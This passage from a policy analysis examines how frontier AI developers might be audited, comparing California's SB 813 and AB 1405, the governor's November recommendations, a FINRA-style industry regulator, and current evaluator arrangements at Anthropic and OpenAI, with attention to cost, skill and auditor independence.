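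The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's 2025 estimate that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which would pay for 14 to 28 employees at $350,000 each. The legislative summary of AB 1405 mentions investigations of alleged misconduct but no routine repeat audits, and SB 813 does not require them either. Gujarat's Board also approved its auditors, but under the old rules those auditors still passed most of the plants that were over the limit.

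A few days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up their implementation and asked experts for further recommendations, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The result came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a scheme in which the state sets baseline standards and developers must accept independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

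Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself, as the Gujarat experiment did. Rob Wiblin, host of a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the state would see auditors' findings without redactions. Companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could stop further development of a model until they did.

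These proposals would remove much of the "soft pressure" if legislators keep the part about assignment, which the report only recommends considering. Companies would still pay the auditors. The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to officials who check auditors.

None of this is law. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four legislators had drafted bills and that Newsom planned another order so that agencies could prepare for them. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement also begins, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes.

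### An industry body on the FINRA model

Several technology executives support a FINRA-style regulator of AI developers like the one Thomas proposes. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body in the summer of 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. However, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

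Unlike an auditing firm's clients, FINRA's members can't choose who examines them. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join, pay FINRA's fees and accept whichever examiners it sends. FINRA employs roughly 4,000 people to oversee a little over 3,000 firms, so private funding can pay for a high ratio of staff to firms. FINRA can also fine members and expel them, which an auditor can't do.

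Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA's oversight of brokers works only because FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and the SEC supervises it. They cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision. An AI body would at first have neither such laws to enforce nor an agency supervising it. It would also be hard to find a board without close ties to a developer, because there are only five frontier developers, compared with 3,000 brokers.

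Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill, which would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models and would override some state laws. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can remove the checker | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The company | The company | The company; the state can end the auditor's official status | Criteria due by January 2028 |
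| AB 1405 | The company | The company | The company; the state can strike the auditor off the register | Register due by January 2029 |
| November recommendations | The company, or possibly the state | The company | The state, by revoking the licence | Bills drafted |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic provides access | Anthropic, by ending access | Six people working since October |
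| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Named in September |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; unclear for the others | OpenAI, by ending access | Agreements signed in November |
| FINRA-style body | The body | Member companies or, in Thomas's plan, sellers of computing power | The body, with a government agency above it | Proposal only |

### Cost, skill and independence

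Private auditors save governments money, but somebody still has to pay them, and a good AI engineer costs about the same at an auditing firm as at a regulator. Governments also save less if officials have to repeat many of the audits.

The number of audits officials need to repeat depends on what an auditor loses if they catch it lying. Suppose each client is worth $1 million a year, a false report keeps a client that would otherwise leave, and officials ban any auditor whose report fails a repeat check. If officials repeat a fifth of the audits, an auditor with 30 clients would lose $6 million on average by lying to keep a $1 million client, so it has good reason to be honest. An auditor with two clients would lose only $400,000 on average, so it gains by lying. Frontier AI has so few developers that most auditors will have only one or two clients. To deter an auditor with two clients, officials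 would have to repeat more than half of its audits, which in the example at the start would take about 38 people instead of 15.

That calculation leaves out professional pride and public reputation, which seem to matter a great deal at METR. But it suggests that the threat of losing a licence is weaker in AI than in accounting, and that having the state assign auditors is more useful. An auditor assigned by the state and paid from a central fund gains nothing by pleasing the company.

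Private organisations currently have a clear advantage in skill. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have tested models for years, and some of their staff would not take a civil service job. But they have too few people. METR has about 30 employees, so sending six to each of five developers would take its entire staff. Reuters reported that the companies were also discussing a rule against evaluators working inside two laboratories at once, which would further limit how many developers the same staff could cover.

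Public inspectors aren't automatically more independent than private auditors, given the evidence of capture at banks, but companies can't choose or dismiss them. In Gujarat, companies' power to do so with their auditors distorted the audits. A government can give private auditors the same protection by law, as the November recommendations suggest, but a voluntary scheme can't, because a company that can end the arrangement can dismiss the auditor.

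### The style that auditors produce

Auditors usually work to a schedule rather than waiting for complaints, so a regulator that relies on them becomes more proactive at little public expense. They are almost bound to be cooperative with companies, because they need access, discuss findings with the people responsible, and can't impose penalties. The harshest thing they can do is refuse to sign a report or publish a critical one.

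Published criticism may somewhat influence companies that care about their reputation or are preparing to sell shares. However, the American paper mills responded to fines but not to formal warnings, and an auditor's report is closer to a warning. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report did not oblige any official to act. California's Attorney General could use such a review as a lead, since SB 53 penalises false or misleading statements, but a poorly supported conclusion is not necessarily false.

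Auditors can also change how officials behave. If auditors gather the evidence, a small staff has more time to bring cases, which would make the regulator more willing to punish. But officials may instead treat a clean audit as a reason not to investigate. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX is a warning. The agency delegated more and more of the certification work to Boeing and ended up knowing too little about the software to ask the right questions.

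The difference may depend on what information officials receive and whether they have lawyers to act on it. SB 813 gives them reports about auditors' methods, which are of little use in a case against a developer. Unredacted findings and a requirement that companies prove they comply would give officials grounds for enforcement. The Government Operations Agency would probably pass most serious cases to the Attorney General, as AB 1405 already provides for cases against dishonest auditors, but his lawyers are busy with a lawsuit against OpenAI.
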